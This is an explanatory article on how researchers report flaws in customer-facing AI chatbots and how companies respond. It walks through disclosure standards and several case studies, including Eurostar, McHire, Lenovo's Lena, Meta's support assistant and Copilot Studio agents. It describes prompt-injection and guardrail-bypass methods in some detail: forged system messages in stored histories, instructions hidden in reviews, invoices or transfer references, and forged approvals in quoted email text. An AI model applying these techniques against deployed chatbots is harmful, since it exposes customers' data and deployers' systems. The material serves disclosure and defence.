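# Vulnerability disclosure programs for AI chatbots: how researchers report flaws and how firms respond

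## What is a vulnerability disclosure program, and how does a report move through one?

A vulnerability disclosure program is a company's published channel and rules for receiving reports of security flaws from outsiders, whether or not it pays for them. A vulnerability here is a weakness that lets someone cross a security boundary, for example by reading another customer's data. Software companies have run such programs for decades. Since early 2023, online shops, universities, local governments and airports have added chatbots based on language models to their public websites. A person who finds a flaw in one of these chatbots generally has to report it through channels that companies built for ordinary software.

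Chatbots can also go wrong without crossing a security boundary. For example, a visitor might talk a shop's assistant into writing computer code or insulting the shop's own products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader word "flaw" for any conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Flaws therefore include all vulnerabilities and many other problems. Each company sets its program's scope, which is the kinds of flaw it accepts reports about and the systems open to testing.

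### The parts of a customer chatbot

A shop's chatbot uses several pieces of software, which often belong to different companies. The deployer is the company that offers the chatbot to its customers, in this case the shop. The chatbot vendor supplies the chat software, and the model developer trained the language model that writes the answers.

The chat window is code that runs in the visitor's browser and sends each message to a server. The server assembles the model's input: the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), the earlier messages, any passages retrieved from the shop's pages, and the new question. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as an order lookup. If it requests a tool, the server runs the tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. A guardrail can block disallowed messages before they reach the model, or disallowed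 answers after the model returns them.

| Part | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|
| Chat window | The chatbot vendor writes it; the deployer places it on its site |
| Server | The deployer or the chatbot vendor, depending on the product |
| System prompt | The deployer, often starting from the vendor's template |
| Guardrail | Any of the three companies, sometimes more than one |
| Language model | The model developer |
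| Tools (order lookup, email, calendar) | The deployer's own systems, or outside services it connects |

In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) analyzed 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made add-ons that small organizations install instead of building a chatbot themselves. They counted 10,417 websites using one of these plugins in August 2024 and 17,474 by April 2025. The plugins connect to the model in one of two ways. In one, common on WordPress sites, the deployer's own server sends requests directly to the model developer, using a key the deployer pays for. In the other, the requests go through the chatbot vendor's server, and the deployer works from a dashboard.

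When a report arrives, a deployer with its own key can check the model developer's logs to see what reached the model. A deployer without its own key has only the dashboard, and most dashboards in the study held too little detail to show this. That deployer may be unable to confirm the report without the vendor's help.

One fault from the study shows how ownership of a chatbot flaw can be split between companies. Eight of the 17 plugins kept the conversation in the visitor's browser and sent it back with each new message, without checking whether anyone had altered it. Model developers label every message with a role, such as "system" or "user", and train models to give system messages the most weight. By editing the stored conversation, a visitor could insert a fake system message, which the model would treat as the deployer's instructions. This is a kind of prompt injection, in which text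 makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. Forging the history made attackers three to eight times more successful at getting unintended behavior, such as code writing, out of the chatbots. Only the plugin maker could fix the code, although the chatbot carried the deployer's name and used another company's model.

### Programs, bounties and penetration tests

Anyone may report to a disclosure program. The company does not choose who tests, when, or what they look at first, although its policy sets limits. Many programs pay nothing. For example, the model policy in the *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, offers no money and forbids researchers from demanding it as a condition of disclosing a flaw.

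A bug bounty is a disclosure program that pays for valid reports. OpenAI invites good-faith reports on its security page and refers researchers to its bounty program for the detailed rules. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model produce content its rules forbid. These bounties are for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological and similar weapons. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's terms cover even faults it has already fixed. Both writers work on AI safety testing and one has reported jailbreaks himself, so they have an interest in the issue, but the terms they quote are clear.

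In a penetration test, by contrast, the company hires a team, agrees the systems and dates with it in advance, and usually decides who sees the results. Hired testers have written permission before they send the first message, while an outsider has only the permission granted by the published policy. NCSC's model policy expressly gives no permission to break the law. Some companies add a safe harbor, a promise to treat good-faith research as authorized. The same people may do both kinds of work. Pen Test Partners, a penetration testing firm, was acting as an outside reporter in its dispute with the rail operator Eurostar.

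### How coordinated disclosure came about

Software makers once tended to prefer keeping faults secret. Secrecy spared them embarrassment, but it left users exposed to anyone who found the same fault independently, and it gave makers little reason to fix it quickly. Some researchers responded by publishing full details immediately, which warned users and put pressure on makers but also gave attackers working instructions before a repair existed.

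Coordinated disclosure sits between the two positions. The researcher first tells those who can fix the fault and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has brokered such arrangements since 1988, passing reports to software makers and publishing advisories. In conventional computing, according to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), most makers and researchers have settled on allowing some time for repair before wider publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this a "hard-won compromise".

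The CVE list, a public catalog that gives each known vulnerability its own identifier, dates from 1999, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). Official guidance came later. CyberScoop reported that CERT/CC released its guide soon after one from a US Commerce Department process and another from the Justice Department. The catalog and guides have not reached every company. CERT/CC still describes companies new to disclosure that respond to their first report with something like the stages of grief, starting with denial and anger.

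### What the standards ask for

Two international standards describe how companies should handle vulnerability reports. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), the European edition of the standard numbered 29147, covers the exchange between a company and outside reporters, including how to receive and acknowledge reports and how to publish advisories. Its companion under the same general title, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), numbered 30111, covers the company's internal work, from verifying the report to developing and releasing the repair. It has clauses for the security team, the product division, customer support, public relations and legal advice, since a report can reach any of them. Standard 29147 applies to reports that arrive from outside the company's organized testing, so it doesn't cover commissioned tests.

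Both standards are voluntary, and 29147 requires a published policy to include only a preferred way to make contact. It recommends that the policy also cover scope, publication, credit and what communication to expect. Legal considerations and the disclosure timeline are optional. A company can therefore comply without telling researchers whether it might sue them or when their findings may become public.

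*A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* (Foudil and Shafranovich, 2022) describes a way to help people find a company's disclosure policy and contact details. The company places a small text file called security.txt in a fixed directory of its website. The file must give a contact and an expiry date, which is meant to keep reports from going to old addresses that nobody reads. It may also link to the disclosure policy, an encryption key and a page thanking earlier reporters.

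The file applies only to the exact domain that serves it, not to subdomains, although a company may extend it to cover its products and services. This limits its usefulness for chatbots. A shop's file directs researchers to the shop, even when the faulty code runs on the chatbot vendor's server under the vendor's domain, which may have a different file or none.

### One report, stage by stage

Kaya and colleagues reported the forged-history flaw to all eight affected plugin makers in October 2024. Together, their experience and the official guidance give a fair picture of the responsibilities researchers and firms have to each other and of where reports stall.

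A finder first has to decide whether to report the flaw. CERT/CC accepts that they may reasonably choose not to, because people are busy and the product is not theirs. Anyone who does pursue a report should show restraint while testing. NCSC's model policy prohibits altering data, disrupting services, running heavy automated scans, deceiving staff, and looking at more data than necessary.

Researchers should also show restraint in the proof, demonstrating the fault and doing nothing more. Kaya's team attacked plugins they had installed on their own test site. They also wanted to know whether real shops were feeding customer reviews to their chatbots, since an attacker could hide instructions in a review. They tested this without planting anything. Of 100 shops, 36 displayed reviews, and the team asked each of these shops' chatbots why a particular customer had complained about a product.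 Thirteen replied with details from the reviews, which was enough to show that strangers' text was reaching the model. Where a fault exposes customer records, the equivalent is to stop at the first record or, better, to test with two accounts the researcher owns.

The researcher then submits a report. NCSC's sample form requires the affected address or product, a description, and the steps to reproduce the fault. Contact details are optional so that people can report anonymously. Chatbot developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a fault they also need the model, its version, how the researcher accessed it, and the location. Of these details, most of the 12 reporting systems in the survey asked only for the model's name. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Many AI researchers did not know that the channels existed, and some developers had two or three addresses for different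 kinds of fault. An unknown number of reports are presumably lost at this stage, before they reach a company.

The company should then acknowledge the report. NCSC's model policy commits it to doing so within five working days. NCSC's advice to recipients begins with reassurance: "You are not under attack, and this is not a cyber incident." It tells them to thank the researcher and avoid forcing a non-disclosure agreement on them. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* similarly advises readers to "presume benevolence", since someone who takes the trouble to write in probably wants the risk reduced. Four of Kaya's eight plugin makers answered within three days.

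When nobody answers a report, CERT/CC advises researchers to give the firm the benefit of the doubt and try again, since silence usually reflects shifting priorities. A researcher can also turn to a coordinator, an outside body that helps the parties reach each other. CERT/CC does this work, and NCSC NZ offers similar help in New Zealand, as described in *How to report a vulnerability*. But NCSC's model policy forbids researchers to communicate a vulnerability by any route not listed in the security.txt file, so if the listed inbox is dead, a researcher can't go to a coordinator without breaking the policy.

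During triage, the company sorts reports by validity, severity and owner, and NCSC suggests aiming to finish within ten working days. An analyst first follows the researcher's steps to reproduce the fault, and should ask for more information if it does not appear. The company then sends the report to whoever can repair the fault, or closes it as out of scope, a duplicate, or useful but not worth fixing. It should tell the researcher which outcome it chose. PlaxidityX's *ISO/IEC 30111:2013 Information Technology*, a summary of the older edition of 30111, also lists a bug belonging to a third party as a reason for a report to leave the process. This is risky for chatbots built from several companies' parts, because a bug can be correctly diagnosed as someone else's and never repaired. NCSC tells recipients to discuss the report with the third party, but Longpre and colleagues found that recipients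 of AI reports do not pass them on by default.

During repair, the company should update the researcher occasionally, and the researcher should be patient; NCSC asks for no more than one inquiry every 14 days. Companies can often fix hosted services quickly because customers have nothing to install. In Kaya's study, the maker of the most widely used plugin already ran a bug bounty and had moved the plugin's conversation history onto the server by December. Another maker replied that some customers' workflows depended on editing messages, so it only logs a warning when it detects a forgery. The rest had either not replied or not yet acted when the study appeared. The eight makers, several of them tiny, don't represent large companies with security staff, but they do resemble the small firms behind many website chatbots.

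Retesting lets the researcher confirm a repair or find that it is incomplete. One plugin in the study exposed its customers' secret keys for the model developer's service, which would have let a stranger use the service at their expense. Its maker only partly fixed the problem, even after a second notice.

Publication follows the repair or the agreed delay. Under the NCSC's model policy, researchers may ask to publish once the company has resolved the fault, and the company asks to coordinate the guidance that users receive. Kaya and colleagues identified the plugins in their paper by number, which was sensible because several still had the fault. Crediting a researcher takes a company little effort. It can list their name on a page of thanks or send a letter, after checking that they want the credit.

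### Where chatbots strain the process

The sequence depends on an analyst being able to repeat the researcher's steps and see the same result. A language model's word choice is partly random, so the same message can produce different answers. Cattell and colleagues write that a model has no distinct exploited and non-exploited state.

Kaya's team planted a malicious product comment and ran each combination of model and settings ten times, counting how often the comment hijacked the chatbot's search tool. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it succeeded in five of ten runs when the system prompt was weakly worded and the retrieved text was attached to that prompt. An analyst who tried once would have had an even chance of closing a genuine report as not reproducible. If an attack works one time in twenty and each try is independent, ten tries will all fail about 60 percent of the time, and an analyst needs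 14 tries for a better than even chance of seeing it at least once. A chatbot report should therefore include the number of attempts and successes as well as the steps, and the company should make enough attempts of its own before it rejects the report or declares the fault repaired.

Chatbot faults can also be difficult to repair. Some are ordinary software faults with ordinary patches. Moving the conversation to the server, for example, fixed the flaw that allowed forged histories. Others come from how the model responds to language, and Cattell and colleagues point out that fixing those may mean retraining the model, changing its design or redefining what it is for. The model developer may also replace a hosted model without notice, so a fault can vanish before anyone has confirmed it. CERT/CC once issued a notice about a weakness common to all classifiers (programs that sort inputs into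 categories) trained by a standard method, gradient descent, but found no obvious recipient for it. The inventors of the method could not repair other people's products, and nobody had a list of the products that used it.

Google has declined to run a disclosure program for jailbreaks on the ground that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Kaya's team tested a quick fix for a related problem, attacks that hijack a chatbot's tools. They rewrote the tools' instructions to resist these attacks, and successful attacks fell by 40 to 75 percent. A deployer could make that change in an afternoon, and it would be well worth making, but a patient researcher who retested the chatbot would probably still get through.

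## What goes wrong in customer chatbots, and how often?

Most of the serious flaws researchers have reported in customer chatbots are kinds of web flaw that predate chatbots, such as a server that trusts data from the browser or a staff login with a guessable password. The language model often just gives outsiders a new way to reach them. The table lists the five main kinds.

| Fault | Cause | Consequence | Repair |
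|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted conversation history | The server accepts earlier messages from the browser without checking them | A visitor can forge the deployer's instructions | Keep the history on the server, or sign each message |
| Answers shown as raw HTML | The page treats the model's answer as web code | A script in an answer runs in a customer's or employee's browser | Convert answers to harmless text before display |
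| Weak identity checks | The chatbot accepts poor proof of who is asking | Strangers read or take over accounts | Require a login, or a code sent to contact details already on file |
| Tools with too much access | The tools use the company's permissions instead of the customer's | One message can extract other customers' records | Limit each tool to the records of the customer who is asking |
| Exposed administration pages | Staff pages have weak passwords or missing permission checks | An outsider can read everyone's conversations | Delete old accounts and check permission for every record |

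Nobody has measured how common these faults are across all customer chatbots. The best figures cover forged conversation histories on small websites. For the other four kinds, we have only individual cases, from which we can learn what a fault leads to but not how often it occurs.

### Conversation histories that a visitor can rewrite

The forged-history flaw affected eight of the 17 plugins in the study by Kaya and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The team found seven of the plugins by searching the WordPress plugin directory, which returned 116 results. They dropped plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, did not use a language model or would not run on their test site. They found the other ten, all commercial products, through search engines and comparison blogs. They installed each plugin and watched the traffic between browser and server.

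To count the websites, the team searched for the distinctive text that each plugin leaves in a page's code. They used the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which covered 38.3 million domains. The eight affected plugins appeared on about 8,000 of the 10,417 websites the team found.

*Wild Chatbots*, an earlier poster by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues from the same group, gives different figures (8 of 20 plugins, on more than 1,500 websites). For the poster, the group searched pages from only about four million domains. The full paper's numbers are the ones to use.

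The figure of 8,000 is too high as a count of working chatbots, because a plugin's code can stay on a page long after the chatbot has stopped working. The team visited 200 of the websites, chosen at random, and only 125 had a chatbot that answered. In automated checks of three popular plugins, between 53 and 96 percent of their chatbots worked. Applying those rates to the affected plugins leaves roughly 5,000 live chatbots. The study did not test the larger customer-service platforms, such as Zendesk and Intercom, which Kaya and colleagues expect to be less prone to such faults.

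The team tested forged chat history on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin, asking each chatbot for its system prompt. A plain request worked 1 percent of the time, and a request backed by a forged message worked about 55 percent of the time. Across all attempts, the team obtained prompts from 219 of the 300 chatbots. Of these prompts, 76 percent were close copies of published templates, so a competitor who extracted one would mostly learn what the vendor has already published in its documentation. Visitors can also use a hijacked chatbot to write code, and the shop pays for it.

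Tools make the same fault more serious. The most popular plugin added support for them in February 2025, and by April the team had found 144 of its chatbots with at least one tool switched on. Of these, 42 had tools built by the website's owner. Leaked descriptions suggested that such tools could look up orders, query databases and help recover passwords. The team did not attack any of them, since a successful attack might have changed a real customer's records.

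Researchers built a simulated shop and tried to make its chatbot post a stranger's link to a Slack channel that the whole company could read. With OpenAI's models, an ordinary typed message almost never worked, but a forged system message worked in 30 to 60 percent of runs, and the strictest system prompt had the worst result. Google's Gemini models posted the link every time, even without a forged message. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so current rates may well be lower.

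Instead of storing the conversation on the server, a plugin's server can digitally sign each message and reject any that are unsigned. The maker of the most popular plugin, which ran on about half of the affected websites, did move the history to the server. But the other seven plugins spread from about 3,800 websites in August 2024 to about 5,700 in April 2025.

The makers' responses also varied by fault. One maker promptly stopped exposing its customers' system prompts in plain text, but attackers could still forge its conversation history. The team told the makers of the two most widely used plugins that attackers could plant instructions in customer reviews, and neither did anything about it.

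*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes prompt injection faults in email assistants, which the researchers reported to 67 vendors. All four makers of the underlying software frameworks acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the 63 application makers did. The reports led to 16 entries in the CVE list, but the faults were still unrepaired when the study came out.

### Answers shown as raw HTML

HTML is the code that tells a browser what to display, and it can include scripts for the browser to run. If a chat window inserts the model's answer into the page as HTML, the browser will run any script the answer contains. This is a form of cross-site scripting, a fault that web developers have been fixing for decades. They normally convert special characters in whatever users type, so that the browser displays them as text. Developers can easily forget to do the same for a chatbot's answer, because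 it seems to come from the company's own system.

In 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found this fault in Lena, the assistant on Lenovo's website. According to their report, *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), a single message of about 400 characters could make Lena put a script in its answer. Lenovo's server then saved the answer with the rest of the conversation. If the visitor asked for a human, a support agent would open the conversation and the script would run again, this time in the agent's browser.

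The script sent out the browser's session cookie, a piece of data that keeps someone logged in. With an agent's cookie, an attacker could enter the support system as that agent and perhaps read other customers' chats. The researchers also suggested that an attacker might be able to run commands on Lenovo's machines, but they did not try this, and it is much less certain than the cookie theft. Lenovo fixed the fault and thanked the researchers.

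Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a flaw in an assistant that the firm's own business bank had added. The assistant could see customer data and take actions such as adding a payee. Within two minutes of using it, one of the firm's researchers had a harmless test script running in the bank's web page. At this point the fault looked minor, because he could attack other customers only by persuading them to paste a strange message into their own chat.

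The researchers looked for ways to get text into another customer's conversation. One was an invoice with instructions hidden in white text on a white background, which a customer might upload to pay it. Another was the reference field of a bank transfer, which anyone can fill in by sending a cent. Banks don't allow this field to contain the characters that scripts need, which protects ordinary web pages, but the assistant could rebuild those characters from written substitutes. A customer who asked it to list the month's transactions could set off a script inside their own logged-in banking session. The script could send requests to the bank as the customer, and a second check on payments would be the only barrier left.

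The transfer demonstration was less complete. In their video, the researchers repeated some of the planted instructions in the customer's question because they were wary of sending too many odd payments through a live bank. The invoice version needed only an ordinary request to add the payee from the document.

They reported the fault on July 13, 2026, heard nothing, and wrote again two days later. The bank acknowledged the second message within ten minutes and announced a fix within three hours. It had at first classed the fault as one that could not affect other customers, and the report might have ended there if the researchers had not explained why this was wrong. Pen Test Partners' four findings about Eurostar's chatbot, which the next section covers, also include answers shown as raw HTML.

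The main fix is to convert the chatbot's answer to plain text. As a backup, a company can add a content security policy, which limits the sources from which a browser may load scripts. Positive Security found no such policy in place to block its test script.

### Weak identity checks

At the end of May 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant for access to them. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force briefly showed pro-Iranian images and messages.

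A video quoted in Schneier on Security's *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026) shows an attacker disguising their location to match the target's, then asking the assistant to add a new email address to the target's account. The assistant sent a verification code to the new address. After the attacker gave it the code, the assistant offered a button to reset the password.

The code confirmed that the attacker controlled the new email address, but not that they owned the account. A code sent to the old address would have stopped the attack. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* points out that the attackers needed no phishing link, malware or access to the victim's email. Instagram says it has fixed the problem. Simon Willison’s Weblog (2026) argues that the case hardly counts as prompt injection. This seems right, because Meta had let the assistant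 take a stranger through the whole account recovery process, so nobody had to trick it into ignoring its instructions.

Inti De Ceukelaire found subtler versions of the same problem in customer-service agents, which are chatbots that can take actions as well as answer. He is a founding member of Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounties for others, and he presented his tests at DEF CON 34, the 2026 edition of a large hacker conference. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) report in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that the tests earned more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends, without automated scanning. They don't break the total down by fault or say how many companies he tested, and Intigriti benefits when more people hunt for bounties. But the companies that paid evidently thought the faults were real.

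Many of the faults came from agents that answer email as well as chat. Some agents used the sender's address to decide whose account to open, but that address is easy to forge. An attacker could forge a victim's address, copy themselves in on the email, and receive the reply with the victim's data in it. Some companies do check that a sender is genuine, but the researcher found that one email could name several senders, so that the security check looked at one name and the agent looked up another. An attacker could also use the victim's out-of-office reply, which is a genuine email from the victim's account and can repeat an instruction that the attacker put in the subject line.

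Other faults involved verification codes. One agent allowed only a few guesses at a code but counted them by the exact text of the email address, so an attacker could get three more guesses by writing the same address slightly differently. This works only if the system keeps the same code between attempts. A company could limit guesses correctly in its chatbot and still have weak checks in its telephone system, which may rely on the caller's number or a few personal details. In one case, the testers took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number.

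He also found that two systems can interpret the same email address differently. Email standards allow comments inside an address, and mail servers ignore them. A customer database might instead treat a comment as a second address and return that person's profile, so an attacker who logs in as themselves receives someone else's data. Companies can avoid this by converting every address to one standard form before any system uses it, and by limiting guesses per account.

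Some companies have an employee approve each action before the agent takes it. De Ceukelaire's tests suggest that this helps less than one might hope, because an attacker can control what the employee sees. An email can carry two versions of its text, a formatted one that the employee reads and a plain one that the agent reads. In another example, an attacker typed a false approval into the quoted lines of an email. The support console displayed those lines as earlier messages from the company's own staff, and the agent treated the approval as permission for a $4,200 refund.

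Chatbots can also pick up false information from a company's own website. Someone posted a comment on a community forum about a promotional code that did not exist. Once the company's software had indexed the page, the chatbot could quote the comment to customers as if it were official. Kaya's questions to shops' chatbots suggested that customer reviews carry the same risk. Companies can prevent this by keeping visitors' comments out of the material that the chatbot searches. Kaya and colleagues built a tool that finds such comments automatically. It made one mistake across ten shopping sites and cost about five cents a page.

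### Tools with more access than the customer

A chatbot's tools often connect to company systems through an account of their own. If that account can read every customer's record, then only the model's good behavior keeps a stranger from reading them too. A human employee may have equally broad access, but nobody can make an employee send out the customer list by writing a confusing email. (At least, not usually.)

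In 2025, the security company Zenity tested how this could affect an agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without code. Microsoft had published a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with the tool. The agent read incoming requests, looked up the client's history and forwarded everything to a suitable consultant.

Zenity's researchers attacked a "slimmed-down replica" of McKinsey's agent that had similar tools, not the agent itself, according to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*. They connected the replica to a Salesforce customer database, which Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, describes as a sandbox (a test copy). No real customer's data leaked.

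The replica agent acted on any email that reached its inbox, and no employee had to click on or approve anything. The researchers first wrote to it, posing as an outsider, and got back the names of its files and tools. They then used those names in further emails to ask for the contents. The agent replied with a complete file of account managers, about ten rows in the replica. After another email, it sent dozens of customer records, as many as would fit in one message.

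Zenity Labs reported the problem to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behavior on March 13 and issued a fix on April 24, and Zenity found the next day that its attack no longer worked. On April 28 Microsoft paid a bounty of $8,000 and rated the flaw critical. From its own tests, Zenity concluded that the fix was mainly a filter that recognizes malicious instructions, and warned that differently worded attacks would still get through. Zenity sells protection for AI agents and so has a reason to say this, but its warning matches what other researchers have found about such filters.

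The number of agents at risk is less certain. In *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter post about the research, Zenity's chief technology officer writes that the company found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Mitchell reports this as 3,500 agents that "remain wide open" to similar attacks, but the original figure is only a count of agents that could be found. Some of them may have had no sensitive data or useful tools, and nobody has published a test of how many would have leaked data.

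Zenity advises letting an agent respond only to approved addresses. This suits an internal assistant, but a customer-service inbox has to accept messages from unknown senders. A better fix for such an agent is to limit what its tools can fetch. The software could identify the customer by a method the sender cannot forge, and let the lookup tool return only that customer's records. The model then could not reveal other customers' records, whatever instructions it followed.

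Permission to change data needs the same care. Tenable (2025), another security company, built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio with a tool for editing bookings. Its researchers asked the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* reports that the agent also gave out credit card details, although all the customer data was invented. A customer might reasonably change the date of a trip, but the tool should never have let them change the price.

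### The administration page behind a hiring chatbot

McHire is a recruitment site that 90 percent of McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants talk to a chatbot called Olivia, made by Paradox.ai. Two security researchers, Carroll and Curry, became curious about it after reading complaints that it gave nonsensical answers. They report in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (ian.sh) that they tried prompt injection without success, because Olivia seemed limited to preset replies.

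They then noticed a login link for Paradox.ai's staff. They entered "123456" as both the username and the password, and became administrators of a test restaurant. The restaurant's only employees were Paradox.ai staff, so this alone exposed very little. But McHire fetched each applicant's chat by its number without checking whether the user was allowed to see it. The researchers applied for a job at the test restaurant and looked up their own application, which was number 64,185,742 or close to it. When they tried a lower number, they got a stranger's name, email address and phone number. The response also included a token that would have let them log in as that applicant.

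The widely reported figure of 64 million comes from this number. Carroll and Curry say the exposed data belonged to more than 64 million applicants, but nobody downloaded or counted the records. In *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox.ai calls them chat interactions rather than job applications and says that most contained no candidate's personal information. The company has an interest in the smaller interpretation, but a record number is not a count of people. A fair summary is that up to about 64 million chat records were accessible, belonging to an unknown number of applicants. The researchers opened seven of these records, and five contained personal data.

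The researchers wrote to Paradox.ai and McDonald's at 5:46 p.m. Eastern time on June 30, 2025. McDonald's replied within 40 minutes, and the password had stopped working by 7:31 p.m. Paradox.ai says it fixed both faults within a few hours, and McDonald's said they were fixed the same day, according to Communications of the ACM. The researchers received confirmation only at 10:18 p.m. the next day, after asking for an update. This doesn't contradict the companies' accounts, since a company can fix a fault well before it tells the person who found it.

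Paradox.ai had published no contact for security reports, so the researchers emailed people at random until they reached the right ones. Afterward, the company added a security address to its website and announced a bug bounty.

The faults had previously gone unnoticed. Nobody had used the test account since 2019, and Paradox.ai admits that it should have closed it. The penetration testers it hired had also missed the problem. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that the company announced in 2019 that it had passed two demanding security audits. Paradox.ai replied that it did not hold its contractors to its internal standards at the time.

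Krebs also found signs of a wider password problem. In June 2025, malware on a Paradox.ai developer's device stole hundreds of mostly weak passwords. One was a seven-digit password that the developer had used for several large customers' accounts. Paradox.ai said that few of the stolen passwords still worked.

### What decides severity

An analyst can judge most chatbot faults by assuming that an attacker controls every word the model writes, then listing what the attacker could read or change. If a shop's chatbot knows only the public product pages and has no tools, the attacker could get little more than free text at the shop's expense or a screenshot of the bot saying something rude. The same message might also hijack a chatbot that can look up any order by its number, but in that case the attacker could read every customer's name and address.

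The analyst also needs to ask who else might see the model's answer and whose text the model reads. Positive Security's bank initially got these questions wrong. A script that runs only in the attacker's own browser is nearly harmless, but it becomes serious if a support agent opens the same conversation or if a stranger can add text to it by sending one cent.

The same fault can therefore become more severe as a chatbot gains new abilities. When Kaya's team began their study in mid-2024, most website chatbots could only produce text, so a forged conversation history did limited damage. Less than a year later, some of those chatbots could send notifications and look up orders. A company that dismisses a report because its chatbot can't access anything important should reconsider it before connecting the chatbot to its order system.

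## What happened when Pen Test Partners reported flaws in Eurostar's chatbot?

In 2025, Eurostar, which runs high-speed trains between Britain and mainland Europe, had a new chatbot on its website that answered customers' general questions. Ross Donald, head of core penetration testing at Pen Test Partners, tried it while using the site and found four weaknesses. His firm reported them on June 11 and heard nothing for almost a month. Before Pen Test Partners published its findings on December 22, Eurostar lost the report, found it again and, according to the researchers, suggested that their persistence might amount to blackmail.

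*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) calls Donald's work a penetration test, but Eurostar had not hired him. He found the flaws during routine testing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). He reported them under Eurostar's published disclosure policy, which invites reports but contains no safe harbor.

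### The four findings

| Finding | What Donald demonstrated | What remained a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| The server checked only the latest message | He altered earlier messages and got past the guardrail | Serious harm, if the chatbot later gained access to personal data |
| The chatbot disclosed its system prompt | It gave him the prompt and the name of its model | Attackers using these details to plan something worse |
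| The page showed answers as raw HTML | His own browser displayed HTML that he had made the chatbot write | Malicious scripts or fake links reaching other customers |
| The server did not verify conversation and message IDs | It accepted simple strings in place of proper IDs | One visitor's script replaying in another visitor's chat |

The first finding resembles the forged histories that Kaya and colleagues found in website plugins. Eurostar's chat window sent the entire conversation to the server with every new message. When a message passed the guardrail, the server gave it a cryptographic signature, a code that outsiders cannot forge. But the server then checked only the signature on the newest message.

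Donald sent a harmless message, which passed the guardrail and received a valid signature. On his own machine, he rewrote an earlier message to contain instructions that the guardrail would have blocked. The server approved the harmless message and sent the whole conversation, including the altered message, to the model. The last message could even be empty, according to Hackaday's *Great Trains Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026).

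To close the gap, the server would have to check every signature, and each signature would have to cover the message's text, its place in the conversation and the conversation's ID. Otherwise an attacker could still reorder approved messages or copy them from one chat into another.

Once past the guardrail, Donald used prompt injection to extract the system prompt and the model's name. The name is weaker evidence than the prompt, because language models often misidentify themselves. He made clear in his account that neither gave him anyone's personal data. Willing suggests that attackers could use a leaked prompt in future attacks to steal such data, which seems unlikely for a chatbot that had none. The prompt was still useful to a tester, because it instructed the model to write its answers in HTML, with links to help articles, and so pointed to the HTML output as the next thing to examine.

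Eurostar's page inserted the chatbot's answers without sanitizing them. Donald got the model to return HTML he chose where a support link would normally go. He used only harmless examples, but the same method could also run scripts in the chat window, as City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports.

The output reached only Donald's own browser, which made the flaw self-XSS, a limited form of cross-site scripting. An attacker would have struggled to get a customer to trigger it, at least by Donald's method, because he put his instructions in an altered earlier message and customers cannot edit earlier messages from the chat window. The usual fix, converting every answer to plain text, would also have removed the links Eurostar wanted. The server could instead have allowed links to Eurostar's own help pages and stripped out all other code.

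The fourth finding is the least developed. Each conversation and message had a UUID, a long identifier that software normally generates at random. A standard random UUID has 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so an attacker could not realistically guess a stranger's. But Eurostar's server also accepted simple strings as identifiers. Donald saw "a clear path" from this to an attack in which one visitor's script would replay in another visitor's chat.

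He did not test that path from end to end. The server would have to store the planted conversation and release it to someone other than its owner, and the victim's browser would have to request the attacker's conversation, which it normally wouldn't do. The first finding also gives some reason to doubt that the path would work. A chat window that resends the whole history each time may hold the only working copy, which would leave the server with nothing to replay unless Eurostar also saved conversations for its staff to read.

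Donald was right not to experiment on other customers. He could have safely tested part of the idea by starting a conversation in one of his own browsers and trying to open it in another. A successful test would have made the finding much stronger.

Accounts differ on whether the researcher tried to reach other people's data. Hackaday writes that he was "unable" to, while City AM quotes Pen Test Partners as saying that "no attempt was made". The quotation is the better evidence, so it remains unclear whether customers' chats were safe. A failed attempt would have been some reassurance that they were.

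Some of the coverage overstated the findings. TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* describes a planted prompt "(possibly)" extracting sensitive customer data, then explains in the next paragraph that the chatbot had no connection to the customer database. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* calls the flaws critical, which Donald's demonstrations don't support.

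### From the first email to publication

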